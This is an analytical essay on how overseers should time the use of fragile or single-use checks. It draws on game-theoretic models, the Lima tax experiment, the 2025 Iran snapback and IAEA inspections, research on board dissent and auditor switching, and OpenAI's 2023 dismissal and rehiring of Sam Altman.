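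Now the enforcer announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al is certain to pay $15 if he violates, so he obeys. The enforcer can then punish Bob, so he obeys too. The enforcer punishes nobody and keeps its one punishment. The same reasoning extends to Charlie, Dan and Edgar, because nobody wants to be the first violator in the announced order. Without such an order, violators find safety in numbers, as Kleiman's 2005 report puts it, and a group can get stuck with many violations and little punishment for each.

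Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested a version of this on 13,432 people in a district of Lima who were late with their property taxes. The district could order about 400 garnishments (seizures of money from bank accounts) a month. It usually threatened most late payers at once and later seized money from some of them. In the new scheme, it ranked late payers by how much they owed and how likely they were to pay, gave about 400 of them deadlines averaging six weeks, and promised garnishment if they missed them. Each garnishment used up some of the district's capacity, so when someone paid instead, the district could threaten another late payer.

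Over five months the new scheme brought in 9.2% more tax than the old one, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few very large payments. The number of garnishments was almost identical, 533 against 531, so the gain came from how the district used its threats. This is good evidence that announcing the order of enforcement can make a limited threat more effective. But late payers also responded strongly to formal legal notices that the district seldom enforced, which the model of fully rational taxpayers does not predict. Some may have reacted to how serious a threat looked rather than to the real chance of a seizure.

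In both examples the enforcer regains the capacity to punish, each round for Al and Bob and each month in Lima. Suppose instead that the enforcer can punish only once. If Al violates, he saves $10 and pays $15, and from the next round on he can ignore the rule for good. With δ = 0.9 that freedom is worth $90, so he comes out $85 ahead even if he is first in line to be punished. An announced order would work with a single-use check if the punishment removed Al, as when a board can dismiss only one of ten managers. The other nine could then ignore the rule, but none of them would want to be the one dismissed.

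Announcing the order in which violators will be punished does nothing to restrain a single party that survives its punishment, because the party that takes the punishment and uses up the check also gets the whole benefit. The same is largely true of a group whose members can compensate each other, even if the enforcer regains the ability to punish every round. If five people break the rule together and the enforcer punishes only Al, the group saves $50 and pays $15, so the other four can easily repay him.

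## When to use a check that may not survive

A single-use check does little to deter a party that can survive the punishment, but the overseer can still use it to stop one serious harm. The overseer then has to choose when to use it, since acting on the first violation may leave nothing for a much worse one later, and waiting too long may mean losing the check without ever using it.

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) studied this choice in wartime deception, where a government that uses a cracked code, a double agent or a new weapon may reveal it. Britain faced this problem with Ultra, its source of decoded German messages. Historians he cites disagree about whether Britain let the German air raid on Coventry succeed to protect Ultra.

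Applying his results to oversight extends them beyond their original setting, because an overseer's powers are usually known and the overseen party partly controls how serious each violation is.

### Waiting for a high enough roll

Axelrod's solution is a threshold rule: use the resource only when the stakes reach a set level. He illustrates it with a die. The number rolled stands for the stakes, and after each roll the player either accepts it or waits for a better one. Axelrod gives the average result for each possible threshold. One simple set of rules that reproduces all six of his figures is a charge of $3.50 for every roll and a prize of $3 for each point on the roll the player accepts:

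| Lowest roll accepted | Average prize | Average cost of rolling | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.50 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $12.00 | $4.20 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $13.50 | $5.25 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $15.00 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $16.50 | $10.50 | $6.00 |
| 6 | $18.00 | $21.00 | −$3.00 |

The best plan is to wait for a three or more, which is worth $8.25, compared with $7 for accepting any roll. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, which together cost more than the prize.

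These figures are averages. Axelrod points out that they don't account for the player's dislike of risk or the chance of running out of money before a good roll. An overseer can similarly run out of time or political support.

Axelrod also proved that a threshold rule is best for this type of problem, but not for a broader class in which the present situation affects what comes next. Suppose a 5 always comes just before a 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one period for the 6 is worth 5.4, so an overseer with a durable unused check should wait at a 5, even if it should act on a 4.

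### Adding the chance of survival

The 2014 model by Axelrod and Iliev uses the two probabilities that describe a fragile check: s, the chance that it survives use, and q, the chance that it survives a period without use. Write x for the stakes in the current period, meaning the harm that an intervention would prevent, and T for the threshold. The overseer sees today's stakes before deciding. It doesn't know future stakes, but it knows how likely each level is. The value V of having a working check at the start of a period is then

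V = Pr(x ≥ T)(E[x | x ≥ T] + δsV) + Pr(x < T)δqV.

The first part covers periods in which the stakes reach the threshold. The overseer then prevents harm averaging E[x | x ≥ T] and still has a check next period with probability s. When the stakes are below the threshold, the overseer prevents no harm and keeps the check with probability q.

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices. Acting is worth x + δsV and holding back is worth δqV, so the overseer should act when x is at least

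T = δ(q − s)V.

The difference q − s is how much using the check lowers its chance of surviving. If the check is just as likely to disappear unused as used, the difference is zero and the overseer has no reason to save it for later.

V itself depends on the threshold, so the simplest method is to try each one. Let the stakes be 1 to 6 with equal probability, with δ = 0.9, q = 1 and s = 0. An overseer that acts at 5 or more does so in one period out of three and prevents a harm of 5.5 on average. That gives V = 1.83 + 0.6V, so V is about 4.58. No other threshold gives a higher value. The table adds two other checks:

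| q | s | Value of the check (V) | What acting gives up, δ(q − s)V | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.58 | 4.13 | act at 5 or more |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.69 | 3.46 | act at 4 or more |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.60 | 1.62 | act at 2 or more |

In the first row, acting gives up the whole future value of a check that would otherwise last indefinitely, so the overseer should let even a harm of 4 pass, though by a narrow margin. In the second, the check has an even chance of surviving use. This makes it worth more than the first check, but using it gives up less, so the overseer should act on smaller harms. In the third, the check has an even chance of disappearing by the next period even if it is not used. The overseer therefore has little future value to preserve and should overlook only the most trivial harm.

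Small mistakes in setting the threshold make little difference. With the first check, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 reduces the value by less than 1%. Raising it to 6 reduces the value by 13%, and acting on the first occasion, whatever the stakes, reduces it by 24%. Rough estimates of s and q may therefore be enough.

Knowing how bad the worst occasions can be is more important. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the stakes of 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the first check, the overseer should then let a 16 pass and wait for a 32. If the stakes never change, waiting gains nothing and the overseer should act at once. A board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, has no list of future stakes and has to guess whether the present occasion is a 4 or a 32.

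How often serious occasions arise also affects the threshold. Axelrod notes that if the risk of losing a resource is constant per year, it makes sense to use it sooner when such occasions are rare, because it must survive longer between them. A check with a 90% chance of lasting each year has a 99% chance of lasting until the next occasion if occasions come monthly, but only a 59% chance if they come every five years.

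The stakes also depend on what the check can affect. In Axelrod's example, a resource for surprise in tank warfare has low stakes in a battle fought mainly in the air, however important the battle. Likewise, a court that can only annul laws has little reason to risk that power in a crisis whose outcome depends on how the police act.

### When the overseen party sets the stakes

Axelrod assumed that the stakes do not depend on whether the owner uses the resource, and Axelrod and Iliev also treated them as outside the owner's control. That is reasonable for a spy agency waiting for a war it can't bring about, but much less so in oversight, because an overseen party that knows the threshold for using the check can keep the stakes just below it.

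This does not always make the threshold a mistake. Suppose the overseer acts only against harm of 5 or more, and the penalty is heavy enough for the party to avoid it. The party still gets opportunities to do harm of 1 to 6, but it stops at 4 when it could do 5 or 6. Average harm falls from 3.5 per period to 3, and the overseer never has to act. With δ = 0.9, the total saving is worth 5, slightly more than the 4.58 in the original model. The threat is also credible, because deterrence from the next period on is worth 4.5, which the overseer would give up to prevent a harm of 5 but not one of 4.

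That result depends on serious opportunities being rare. If the party could do harm of 6 in every period, and stopped at 4 only because of the check, future deterrence would be worth 18. The overseer would not give up 18 to prevent a harm of 5 or even 6, so the party would have no reason to stop at 4. The party can also use salami tactics, doing harm in a series of small steps that each stay below the threshold.

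The party can also disguise the stakes. Suppose that half of the 5s and 6s pass for 4s. An overseer that still waits for an apparent 5 or 6 now acts half as often, and the value of its check falls from 4.58 to 3.67. It should act on an apparent 4 as well, because the average harm behind an apparent 4 is now 4.75. This raises the value to 4.55. An overseer that suspects disguise should lower its threshold, and if every occasion looks the same, it has no reason to wait past the first.

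A good method of disguise may stop working once the overseer has seen through it, so the party has a reason to save it for when the stakes are high. A long record of honest reports about small matters is then weak evidence about what the party will report when much more is at stake. Axelrod suggests that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate.

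Sometimes the parties can agree in advance on how the stakes will vary. Axelrod remarks that treaty drafters can divide implementation into stages with roughly equal stakes, as in staged troop withdrawals and some arms-control agreements, so that neither side has a reason to break the treaty by surprise at any stage. Suppose a government that breaks a treaty loses cooperation worth 4. If it would gain 1, 1 and 7 by cheating at three successive stages, it will cheat at the third, but if the same total is split into 3, 3 and 3, it won't cheat because it would lose more than it gained at every stage.

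Equal stages help only because the gain from cheating at each stage is smaller than the resulting loss. If cheating led to no loss, equal stakes would be a reason to cheat immediately, as in Axelrod and Iliev's case of constant stakes. An overseer could likewise give a new chief executive spending authority in steps, each too small to make a breach worthwhile.

### A power with an expiry date

Some powers lapse on a known date. The formula above assumes that q is the same in every period, so it doesn't cover these cases, but they can be solved by backward induction. Suppose the first check in the table expires after a fixed number of periods. In the last period, the overseer should act on anything worth more than the direct cost of acting, since the check can't be saved for later. The check is worth 3.5 in that period, so holding it back one period earlier is worth 0.9 × 3.5, or 3.15, and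 the overseer should act at 4 or more. The same threshold applies with three or four periods left. With five or more left, the overseer should wait for a 5 or more.

The UN Security Council created such a power over Iran in 2015. Its resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions and endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Under a procedure known as "snapback", a state in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions. According to the text of the resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), all its provisions would end ten years after the deal's "Adoption Day", so snapback would expire in October 2025.

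Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal in February 2021, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom waited another four and a half years to use snapback. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they requested it in late August 2025 and that the sanctions returned on 28 September. Because of the 30-day wait, a request made after about the middle of September would have come too late, so the three governments acted roughly three weeks before their last chance.

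This fits the model well. The three governments let serious breaches pass while the power had years to run, and acted when it was about to lapse. Acting also replaced the expiring power with six older resolutions that do not lapse on that date, an advantage the model leaves out. But the governments might have acted that summer without any deadline, because the stakes had risen. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, nobody outside Iran could say where its most highly enriched uranium was.

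The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had a comparable power with no expiry date. In June 2025 it found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that gives inspectors access to Iran's nuclear material. The board could then report Iran to the Security Council, but it put this off in June, September and November 2025 and in March 2026 (UK government, 2026, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, the first such referral of the country in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

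The contrast suggests that the deadline influenced the timing of snapback, though two decisions by different bodies are weak evidence. The model also doesn't explain the board's delay very well. The board can report a country more than once, so s is fairly high and, under the model, it is better to use the power early. The UK government said the board delayed to give Iran more time to change course.

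### Inspections after snapback

Snapback was designed to be used only once, but the three governments also had to consider whether using it would make them lose another check, the inspections. The June strikes had already halted most inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began on 13 June and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. By early September the agency had returned to only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged.

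On 9 September 2025, while the snapback request was pending, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran said it would suspend the agreement in response to the return of sanctions. On 20 October, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran had done so, carrying out an earlier threat by the foreign minister, according to the JNS news report *IAEA*.

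Inspections continued all the same. After the agency complained on 6 October about blocked visits, it carried out three inspections at Bushehr and seven in Tehran, at four other undamaged facilities. By 12 November it had still received no official notice that the Cairo agreement was void. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* records that Iran sent that notice on 20 November, after the agency's board passed a new resolution, and that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying that the agreement stopped being the basis for inspections once the sanctions returned.

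The next large loss of access followed another military attack. In February 2026 the agency reported that Iran had let inspectors into "each of the unaffected nuclear facilities at least once" since June 2025, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the agency stopped its verification work in Iran for a second time. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency returned to Bushehr at the start of June but had no access to any other declared facility.

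| Period | Bombed sites | Undamaged sites |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 strikes to the return of sanctions | no inspections | almost only Bushehr |
| Return of sanctions to late February 2026 | no inspections | Bushehr and other facilities |
| After the attacks of 28 February 2026 | no inspections | only Bushehr |

After September 2025, access widened at the undamaged sites and stayed at zero at the bombed ones, where it had been since June. If snapback had been the main cause of the loss, access should have shrunk after that date, so the timing suggests that the strikes were the main cause. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman also named the attacks as the principal cause in November 2026. Iran has an interest in blaming its attackers, but it had earlier blamed snapback just as readily.

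Snapback may still have deprived the inspectors of a chance to return to the bombed sites. The Cairo agreement was 19 days old when sanctions returned, and the 30-day countdown had begun before it was signed, so we can't tell how Iran would have treated the agreement without the countdown. The strikes had weakened Iran's threat to retaliate. A government that has already shut inspectors out of almost every site has little access left to withdraw, so snapback becomes worth using even when less is at stake.

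The three governments' gains were mostly legal. The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and the agency to verify that it has done so. In June 2026 the agency reported that it could not verify the suspension or the size of Iran's uranium stockpile. Its last estimate of the stockpile, for the day the strikes began, included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

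The board's referral in September 2026 had not reopened the sites to inspectors by late November either. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only one site, Bushehr, in the previous quarter.

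## Directors and auditors whom managers can replace

Chief executives often help choose their overseers, whereas Iran could keep inspectors out of its nuclear sites but could not choose who ran the agency that sent them. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) cites survey evidence suggesting that chief executives have a major say in who joins a company's board. Managers may also be able to replace the auditor who checks their accounts.

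### The danger of dissenting alone

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modelled a board of two directors whom the chief executive can eject. Each director privately learns something about the executive's ability, then decides whether to reveal bad news by opposing the executive. A dissenting director who ends up in the minority may lose the seat, because the executive stays in office and can retaliate.

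A director with bad news therefore has to guess what the other director knows. In ordinary times, it is safer to assume the other has seen nothing alarming, so both support management and the vote is unanimous. In a crisis, when the company's troubles are obvious to everyone, each can expect the other's support against management, and a board that looked passive for years may suddenly act.

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu open their paper with Emerson's advice that anyone who shoots at a king must kill him. In their model, directors who remove an executive keep their seats, but a director who tries and fails may never vote again.

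Dissent is rare, occurring in about 1% of board decisions according to Fortune (2026), but fear is only one possible reason. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) show that a deadlocked board can keep a chief executive every director thinks is bad, even if nobody fears punishment. Directors may also not see intervention as their job. The University of Georgia describes research in which the overwhelming majority of board members said they did not feel they had a regulatory role.

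### A majority that stays silent

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu extend the problem to boards of any size. In their model, directors own shares, so a bad executive costs them money, but a director who votes to dismiss the executive and is outvoted incurs a "dissent cost", such as not being nominated again.

The following numbers illustrate the problem with three directors, two of whom must agree to dismiss the executive. The executive and any replacement each have a 50% chance of being bad. Each director receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and a bad executive costs each director 10. Consider a director who has received a bad signal and expects the other two to vote according to theirs:

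| Signals of the other two | Probability | Effect of voting for dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0.52 | none, since the executive goes anyway |
| One bad, one good | 0.32 | the executive goes, which saves 3 on average |
| Both good | 0.16 | the vote fails and the executive punishes the director |

In the middle row, two bad signals and one good one leave an 80% chance that the executive is bad. Keeping the executive then costs 8 on average, compared with 5 for a replacement, so the saving is 3.

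Voting for dismissal therefore brings an expected gain of 0.32 × 3, or 0.96, against a 16% chance of punishment, so it is worthwhile only if the punishment is a loss of 6 or less. If losing the seat is a loss of 10, a director with bad news does better to vote for the executive, even if the other two would vote honestly. Once all three reason this way, the executive stays even when all three have bad news, which together would mean a 98% chance that the executive is bad.

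Directors can stay silent even when the punishment for dissent is small. If each expects the others to support the executive, a lone vote for dismissal is certain to fail, so nobody wants to cast it.

Public results change the calculation, because they affect what each director expects the others to have seen. Suppose published results move the chance that the executive is bad from 50% to 30% or 70%, while the prospects for a replacement stay the same:

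| Published results | Chance that the executive is bad | Largest punishment at which honest voting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 1.6 |
| Neutral | 50% | 6 |
| Bad | 70% | 13.2 |

With a punishment of 10, honest voting is worthwhile only after bad results. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu reach the same conclusion in general terms. Bad public news makes directors more willing to act on what they know, but a director with private reasons for concern may stay silent when public news is good. This may explain why boards wait to act until shareholders have already lost a lot of money, which is too late to prevent much of the harm.

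In the model, the directors talk before they vote, but the executive may find out what each of them said. With a punishment of 10, honest discussion is worthwhile in the three-director example if the chance of a leak is 60% or less. Under Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's formula, it would be worthwhile here even if a leak were certain, because the formula counts every dismissal that follows an honest report as a result of that report, including those that would have happened without it.

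A larger board has more information among its members, but it needs more votes for a majority. Directors who are company insiders know more about the executive than outsiders do, but the executive can punish insiders more easily.

An executive's retaliation can also harm the whole company. *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a 2026 Delaware court opinion, describes three directors at odds with a chief executive who had once fought back against his cousins by leading a weeks-long staff walkout and customer boycott. The walkout and boycott nearly destroyed the company, and the directors badly wanted to avoid a repeat. They began by giving him a list of straightforward governance issues. He made a few token gestures but held firm on the main points.

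Overseers have more leverage if they can threaten to leave together and take something valuable with them. *Owning What Can Quit* (2026) analyses academic journals whose editorial boards oppose the owner's choice of a new editor. In its model, the owner takes a threat to resign seriously if the board could carry the journal's reputation to a new title, but not if its members can only leave one by one. Company directors rarely have that option, because the business stays with the company when they leave.

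### What happened to directors who dissented in China

In most countries, individual directors' votes are not public. China has required listed companies to publish them since 2004, and *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) used these records to follow directors who opposed management. It covers 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Independent directors have no significant business ties to the company, though management or large shareholders often nominate them.

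Boards where directors dissent may differ from other boards in many ways, so Jiang and colleagues mainly compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal. This comparison rules out explanations based on the company, the year or the proposal, but it cannot explain why most boards have no dissent. They estimated that dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings.

In about two thirds of the cases, only one director dissented. Younger directors and those with more press coverage or more board seats were more likely to dissent. Lawyers dissented most often, and the heads of other companies least.

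The clearest evidence that directors feared losing their seats comes from China, where a rule limits them to two three-year terms at a company. Directors in their first term can hope for reappointment, but those in their second cannot be reappointed. When a board split, first-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues, against an average dissent rate of 34%. Greater experience does not seem to explain the gap, because it remained when Jiang and colleagues accounted for how long each director had served in the industry.

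Dissenters did pay a price:

| Outcome | Dissenters | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Left before the end of the term | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Reappointed | 44.6% | 55.6% |

Compared with other directors on the same board, dissenters had roughly twice the odds of leaving early, though the difference was clear only among younger and less well-known directors. Jiang and colleagues cannot prove that dissent caused these exits. But dissenters who sat on several boards kept their other seats about as often as their fellow directors did, so they do not seem to have been retiring from board work altogether.

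Other companies rewarded the dissenters, who gained an average of 0.15 more seats elsewhere over the next three years than colleagues who had served on the same board. The gain was concentrated among directors who had no press coverage or no other seat, perhaps because the market learned more about them from their dissent. The gain is of the same order as an 11-point drop in the chance of reappointment, so it may have roughly offset that loss.

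Dissent also seemed to offer some protection from regulators. When a company was punished for wrongdoing, its independent directors faced a 44% chance of a personal penalty, and dissent reduced that to about 31%. But once anyone on a board had dissented, regulators tended to treat everyone on it alike, so a silent director could get much of the protection while a colleague took the risk of dissenting.

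On these figures, most Chinese directors who dissented could do so again, since nearly nine in ten served out their terms. The risk of being removed for dissenting was probably higher for directors who stayed silent, because those who were sure they would be removed had the strongest reason not to dissent and so are largely missing from the data.

The votes also had effects outside the boardroom. Companies passed 92% of the disputed proposals anyway, but their share prices fell by an average of 2 to 2.6% around the announcement, and banks lent them less over the following year. Dissent almost always led the securities regulator to investigate. The company could not undo these effects by replacing the director afterwards. When a director's vote stays secret, it has none of these effects, and the company can remove the director without public consequences.

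The rewards may not carry over to other countries either. In Levit and Malenko's model, directors' concern for their reputations makes strong governance systems stronger and weak ones weaker, because a reputation for dissent helps a director's career where most companies want vigilant directors and harms it where most want compliant ones. In the United States, Bates, Becher and Wilson (2016) found that directors who left companies after poor performance were significantly less likely to get new board seats. Directors who stay silent can therefore also hurt their careers if the company goes on to do badly.

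### Auditors who give bad news

An external auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they give a fair picture. A "qualified" opinion records a reservation, which can alarm investors and lenders. Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion.

Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that American companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, but found little sign that the change led to a cleaner opinion the next year. This suggests that dismissal punishes the auditor who gave the last opinion without getting the company a better one. The new auditor would then still act as a check on managers.

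Comparing companies that switched auditors with companies that didn't can be misleading, however, because those that switched may have been in worse shape. Suppose 100 companies switch after a qualified opinion, and 60 of them get another qualified opinion from the new auditor. Of 100 companies that keep their auditor after a qualified opinion, 60 also get another, so switching seems to make no difference. But if the old auditors would have issued another qualified opinion to 80 of the companies that switched, switching led to 20 more clean opinions.

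Lennox (2000) tackled this problem in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, using data on British companies. He estimated the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching auditors. He included companies that stayed with their auditor because keeping a lenient auditor is also a way to shop. He found that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often under the opposite choice, which suggests that opinion shopping works.

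Lennox asked the better question, because the relevant comparison is with the opinion the same company would have received from the other auditor. Nobody can observe that opinion, so his answer depends on how well his statistical model captures the differences between companies. Together, the two papers make it likely that managers punish auditors for unwelcome opinions and fairly likely that they sometimes obtain more favorable ones.

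The threat of dismissal may also influence auditors when clients don't replace them. Suppose a client brings an auditor a profit of 10 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the profits from next year on are worth 90 today. If a qualified opinion raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, it costs the auditor 18 on average. The auditor will give a clean opinion unless the expected cost of doing so, through lawsuits or a damaged reputation, is more than 18. If the auditor had to leave in two years anyway, the expected loss from a qualified opinion would be only about 3.4. Chinese directors in their last term were in a similar position.

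An auditor who softens an opinion for this reason keeps the client, so counting dismissals would miss such cases.

### When a friendly board learns more

Boards that seldom intervene may also have a good reason. Adams and Ferreira (2003), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, point out that directors advise managers as well as monitor them, and depend on them for information in both roles. A manager who shares more gets better advice, which makes the company more valuable. But the same information helps the board judge the manager's ability, which can only hurt a manager whose job is already secure.

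Suppose a manager owns 2% of a company and values their job at $3 million. If the manager shares what they know, the board's advice will add $10 million to the company's value, of which the manager gets $200,000. If sharing raises the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, it costs the manager an expected $300,000, so the manager keeps quiet. A board that monitored less closely might cut the added risk to five points, an expected loss of $150,000, and the manager would share. Shareholders would gain the $10 million but would sometimes keep a weak manager for longer.

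Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may prefer a board that commits in advance to monitoring less. They find some support in data on the share of outsiders on boards, but that share is only a rough measure of how closely a board monitors. They also suggest separating the board's advising and monitoring roles, as some European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. The manager can then seek advice without giving the monitors more evidence.

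The argument is another reason not to judge boards by how often they intervene. It also adds a drawback of dismissal that is missing from the other models, which is that the next manager may tell the board less. But it does not justify directors staying silent out of fear. The board in Adams and Ferreira's model gives up some monitoring in exchange for information, while a director who keeps quiet to protect a seat gets nothing for the shareholders. The votes could look the same in both cases, so the way to distinguish them is to check whether managers bring the board bad news early.

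The model also assumes that the board starts with a good opinion of the manager and can later verify what the manager tells it. It is therefore of little use for understanding a board that already has serious doubts about its chief executive or cannot check what it is told.

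## OpenAI's board after it dismissed its chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had serious doubts about their chief executive, Sam Altman, and could not easily check what he told them. One director, Tasha McCauley, later testified to "real doubts" that the board could trust what he said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She was a witness in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The trial, held in Oakland in spring 2026, produced sworn accounts from most of the people involved in Altman's dismissal and return.

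### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board still governed everything, including the commercial side. According to OpenAI (2023), most directors were independent, and those directors held no equity. A nonprofit has no owners, so no investor could vote the directors out. McCauley said the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

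On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and announced that Brockman would stay on as president, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions reports of three more departures, including the director of research.

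Murati then pushed for Altman's return. On 19 November Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, took over from her. He threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the shake-up. Neither of the two interim chief executives the board had appointed would defend its decision.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create a project for the two men and any staff who left with them. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Whatever the company intended,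 its offer meant that OpenAI's staff could leave for jobs at Microsoft.

On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, reports that his conditions for returning included the departure of the original board and a say for Nadella in choosing the new one. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo was still on the board in March 2024:

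| Director before the dismissal | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | chief executive | returned as chief executive in days and as a director in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | president and chairman | quit, then returned to the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | chief scientist | changed sides and was off the board by March 2024 |
| Helen Toner | researcher at Georgetown University | left the board |
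| Tasha McCauley | technology entrepreneur | left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | chief executive of Quora | stayed on the board |

### What the witnesses and the review said

Sutskever testified that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and had spent months gathering evidence. He confirmed writing a memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of pitting executives against one another, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Toner said that Sutskever's approach to the board was a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman, but that there was no single cause. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board.

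Within days, Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He seems to have changed his mind mainly about what removing Altman would do to the company, rather than about Altman's conduct.

Murati's evidence is the most useful for judging why the dismissal failed, because she shared many of the directors' complaints. She describes Altman telling different people opposite things and undermining her in her job (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she wanted him to stay as chief executive, feared that the company would fall apart, and pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully.

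The new board had already commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's published summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It said the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also said they had moved quickly, had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company.

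The review's finding about trust is convincing because the former directors said much the same under oath two years later. Its judgement that removal was not required deserves more caution, because the board that commissioned the review had already taken over from the dismissed executive's critics and published only a summary.

The trial also left open whether the directors were right. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

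### Did the board ever have the power?

In a 2024 podcast clip that Musk's lawyer played in court, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that in practice "it didn't quite work". He called this a kind of governance failure. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

The directors brought Altman back and chose their successors with the same legal powers they had used to dismiss him. Nobody overruled them. They acted because they risked being left in charge of a company with no staff, and stronger legal protection for their seats would have done little to reduce that risk.

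One of at least three possible explanations for what happened is that the board could use its power to dismiss Altman only once. He made the directors' departure a condition of his return. If they had not dismissed him, they could probably have kept their seats and their formal power for years.

Another explanation is that the board had a usable power but used it badly. It had months of evidence but made no public case, and Murati, its chosen successor, wanted Altman back. On this view, better preparation would have given the check a better chance of surviving. But the directors may have acted in haste because sounding out Murati, the staff or Microsoft could have warned Altman and given him time to organize against them.

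Alternatively, the board may never have had the power to dismiss its chief executive in practice, because staff and capital could leave whenever they disliked how the board used it. The dismissal would then have exposed an existing weakness. OpenAI's staff had leverage like that of journal editors who can take a journal's reputation to a new title.

An invented example shows how the last two explanations can both be partly right. Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 10 to an employee if most colleagues stay and 2 if most leave, while a job elsewhere is worth 4. The employee stays if the chance that most colleagues will stay is at least 25%. If Microsoft then offers everyone a job worth 8, the chance must be at least 75%. A convincing public case from the board might still keep it above 75%, but after the offer, much less doubt about whether colleagues will stay is enough to make an employee leave.

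Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What we know so far |
|---|---|---|
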